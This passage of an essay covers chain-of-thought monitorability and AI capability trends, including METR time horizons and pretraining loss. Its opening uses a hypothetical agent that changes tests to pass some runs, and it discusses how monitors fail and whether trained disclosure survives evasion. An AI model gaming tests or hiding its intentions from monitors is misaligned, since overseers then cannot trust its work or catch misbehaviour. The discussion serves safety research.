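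The paper separates three ways monitoring can fail: the trace may lack the necessary information, it may contain that information in a form readers can't understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. Earlier measures covered some of these failures. For example, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed scoring traces for legibility (how easily a reader can follow them) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer they contain).

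Missing information is the hardest failure to repair from outside the model. We can describe it with a standard formula from information theory. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $B$ the behavior that a monitor wants to predict. The information that the trace adds is

$$I(B;Z\mid X) = H(B\mid X) - H(B\mid X,Z)$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the booking agent changes the test in half of its runs and repairs the program in the other half. From the prompt alone, a monitor faces one bit of uncertainty. If the trace always allows it to predict the choice with 90% confidence, and that confidence is justified, 0.47 bits remain and the trace has added 0.53. If the agent writes the same sentences whatever it is about to do, the trace adds nothing, and no improvement in the monitor will help.

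Training can increase this quantity even where the agent doesn't need to reason in text. The booking agent could recognize which edit to make in one pass and still learn to write beforehand that it is about to change the test. It wouldn't need that sentence to make the edit, but a monitor could use it. Monitoring can therefore still work when written reasoning is unnecessary for the task, if developers can train agents to write down what they are about to do reliably enough.

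It is unclear how reliable such a habit would be. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether its gains would survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at completing tasks without a chain of thought. Later training that rewards only task success would do nothing to preserve sentences that don't help with the task. Researchers could test this by continuing to train a model on ordinary tasks, then checking whether its traces still reveal misbehavior that it can carry out without writing anything.

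## Trend data: what reasoning gains say about future capability

A model gains less from reasoning when its reasoning gets worse or when the model gets better at answering without reasoning. Someone forecasting AI progress can't tell which has happened from the size of the gain alone.

### A smaller gain from a better model

Suppose researchers run an old model and a new one on the same tasks with the same tools.

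| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| New | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

Reasoning adds half as many points to the new model's score as to the old model's, but the new model scores higher both with and without reasoning, so the smaller gain doesn't indicate that progress is slowing. Counting points also exaggerates the decline in reasoning's benefit. Without reasoning, the old model fails 60% of the tasks and the new model fails 35%. Reasoning eliminates a net 50% of the old model's failures and 43% of the new model's.

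How much of the whole rise, from 40% to 80%, we attribute to reasoning depends on which change we make first. Reasoning accounts for 30 of the 40 points if we turn it on in the old model and then replace the model, but only 15 if we replace the model first. Both calculations are correct, because either improvement could have supplied the 15 points by which they differ. Averaging the two gives reasoning 22.5 points, but splitting the overlap equally is only a convention.

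A flat effort curve, with about the same score at every effort setting, is evidence only that one model, on one set of tasks and with one set of tools, gains little from more reasoning over the range tested. Whoever runs that agent can save money by lowering the effort, but reasoning might add more on harder tasks or with other tools. The curve also gives no information about how well the next model will score.

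### Four sources of progress

Developers improve agents mainly through pretraining, reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and better tools. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives a model its knowledge and much of what it can do in one step.

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, reasoning and tool use each affect how much the others help. With DeepSeek-AI's reinforcement learning method, a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts fail. If it solves a hard problem 1% of the time, only 15% of these groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If better pretraining raises that rate to 5%, 56% of them do, so the model can learn from almost four times as many groups. It may then learn to reason at length and use its tools well. A researcher who turned reasoning off in the trained model would attribute the whole drop in performance to reasoning, although the gain also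 depended on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The research group Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability around the time that reasoning models appeared. But developers began to use more test-time compute, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning within the same few months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which would mean that part of the acceleration on the other measures depended on tools and repeated attempts.

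Comparing developers gives a little evidence about why progress sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, whereas many people attribute the later change to AI agents that help with AI research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a method that each company adopts once produces one lasting increase in speed, while agents that speed up research could keep increasing it.

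### How METR estimates time horizons

METR's time horizons combine all four sources in one number. To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits the same kind of curve that gave Astra's no-CoT horizon. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the agent succeeds half the time on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

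Most of the figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
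| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year. Among models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, or grew 6.9-fold a year. Forecasts that used the older trend soon looked too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks.

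The upper limit of 66 hours reflects a shortage of long tasks, which also made Astra's no-CoT horizon hard to estimate. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

Errors in the human times affect the time horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike changes every horizon by the same factor. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder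 tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

Multiplying the time horizon by ten is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid early growth in horizons may have required only modest gains in ability.

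*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November 2026 update on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had the models design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason not to extend the trend from automatically scored tasks to research as a whole.

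### How effort changes a time horizon

A time horizon measures a model together with its tools, effort setting and token limit. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software around the model, and afterwards checks that the agent had enough tokens. When METR switched to new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Those changes are well within the margins of error, but a more sensitive task-by-task comparison of scores confirmed that o3 did better with the old software.

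A small effect of effort on an agent's score can be a large effect on its horizon. Suppose that higher effort raises success from 50% to 55% on tasks as long as the agent's current horizon. If $k$ again measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/k}$$

With $k = 0.6$, the horizon becomes 40% longer. At a doubling time of 131 days, that equals about two months of progress. Yet FutureSearch's experiments with more than 150 tasks would probably have missed a five-point difference. An effort curve can therefore look flat in a study of that size even when there is a gain that matters to a forecaster.

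In a July note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) also considers how scores rise with spending. It generally draws agents' curves as leveling off sooner than people's, which it thinks is accurate for most tasks today, though it says this could change. On such tasks, the last part of a large budget adds little to an agent's score, while a person given more time keeps making progress.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

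On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of its base models that leaves out effort, tools and reinforcement learning altogether. A base model is the result of pretraining alone. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, on a text of $N$ tokens:

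$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

For each token $x_i$, $p$ is the probability that the model gave it based on all the tokens before it. The loss is lower when these probabilities are higher.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same material from OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct token a typical probability of 50% would reach 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% at the new one.

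The factor of seven depends partly on how slow the earlier progress was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated improvements at once when it solved the problem. The pace of research need not have changed suddenly. Since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which steady work might have produced. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

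Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, in METR's reading of the curve, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The speedup may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which supports gw's account. The two companies used different test data, so we can't compare their slopes directly.

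The break could also be less sharp than it looks. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

### What lower loss predicts about agents

Lower pretraining loss goes with higher no-CoT ability, so it should make a model better at work it can do in one pass. It is a much weaker guide to what an agent can do over many steps. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and o3 had a score of 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

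In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common loss limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. A company at the limit could therefore keep building much stronger agents without crossing it.

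Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss fell without a matching acceleration in two capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in that ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes.

We can illustrate this with a simple equation, which is not METR's own. Let $a$ be what a model can do with a single token of output, and $b$ what it gains each time its number of tokens $T$ doubles:

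$$\text{ability} = a + b\log_2 T$$

With 1,024 tokens, or ten doublings, a model with $a = 10$ and $b = 1$ has an ability of 20. Raising $b$ to 1.5 brings it to 25, and so does raising $a$ to 15. An index that doesn't limit how much models write would show the same progress in both cases, but only raising $a$ is likely to lower the loss. If OpenAI mostly improved $b$ in 2024 and 2025 and then mostly improved $a$, its models' loss could suddenly fall faster while their capability scores kept rising at the same rate.

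Effort curves can therefore help with forecasting. A higher $b$ makes the curve steeper, and a higher $a$ raises the whole curve without changing its slope. Researchers could run successive models on the same tasks at several effort settings to see whether $a$ or $b$ had improved. A single flat curve shows only that $b$ is small for that model on those tasks.

### Is longer reasoning running out of money?

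One view is that much of the trend comes from developers spending more on test-time compute, which they can't keep doing. If each doubling of compute adds about the same improvement, steady progress requires exponential spending. Ten doublings raise a $1 bill to $1,024, and at some point hiring a person is cheaper.

Toby Ord has argued that METR's trend could mislead for this reason. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year and the bill per task also triples, an agent's price remains the same multiple of a person's. If the bill grows faster, part of the trend comes from more lavish spending. Let $d_H$ be the time in which horizons double and $d_C$ the time in which the bill for a task of that length doubles. After a time $t$, the price of an agent relative to a person has changed by a factor of

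$$2^{\,t/d_C - t/d_H}$$

With horizons doubling every 131 days, agents would become 1.8 times as expensive relative to people in a year if the cost of running them on tasks at their horizon doubled every 100 days, and half as expensive if it doubled every 200 days. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees with Ord, and a reader's comment there proposes comparing these doubling times as a test. Horizon data alone can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't include cost.

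Any one model does face a limit on test-time compute, but that limit explains 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. In those two years, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed while its models learned to reason at length. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index still rose by almost five points between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December. More test-time compute could explain some of that rise, but so could better reinforcement learning.

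In 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics when neither model wrote out any reasoning, so longer written reasoning can't have produced that gain. It also can't directly lower pretraining loss. Both improvements may still have required a lot of computation, since a larger model uses more for every token, but they don't depend on longer answers.

### Reasoning as training data

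On another view, progress comes largely from compilation, in which developers train each new model on its predecessor's successful reasoning so that it can do immediately what the older model worked out slowly. In the table at the start of the section, the new model scores 65% without reasoning, close to the old model's 70% with reasoning. Compilation would produce this result, but so could better pretraining on ordinary text.

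AlphaGo Zero is the clearest evidence that such a cycle can work, because its network learned from its own search. The published evidence for language models is less direct. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of the best public data and the best public training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. These improvements were mostly independent, unlike the gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning.

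This makes it plausible that good new data could speed up pretraining, but Patel and Han did not test data written by models. They call the value of such data a crucial open question, because companies can't keep finding more human text. They also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. The factor of 3.7 may understate how much methods matter, since Patel and Han say that many of the new methods mainly made it possible to train larger models at all.

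The fall in loss and the jump in no-CoT ability in 2026 fit the idea that reasoning became training data, since they came after more than a year in which reasoning models had produced many worked solutions. But the timing also fits gw's explanation that OpenAI caught up on delayed pretraining. A developer could test between these explanations by training two base models with equal compute, one on ordinary data and one with successful reasoning runs mixed in. If compilation is responsible, the second model should do better on new problems that it has to answer without reasoning first.

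Compilation works only if the model can train on answers better than its first response. If reasoning doesn't raise success on a task, training on the reasoned answers adds little, unless developers can pick out the best of many attempts. They can do that for code with automatic tests. Nobody has an equally easy way to pick the best research direction, and models were weaker at that kind of judgment in METR's November results. A lack of gains from reasoning is therefore a worse sign for future progress when good answers are hard to check than when a program can check them.
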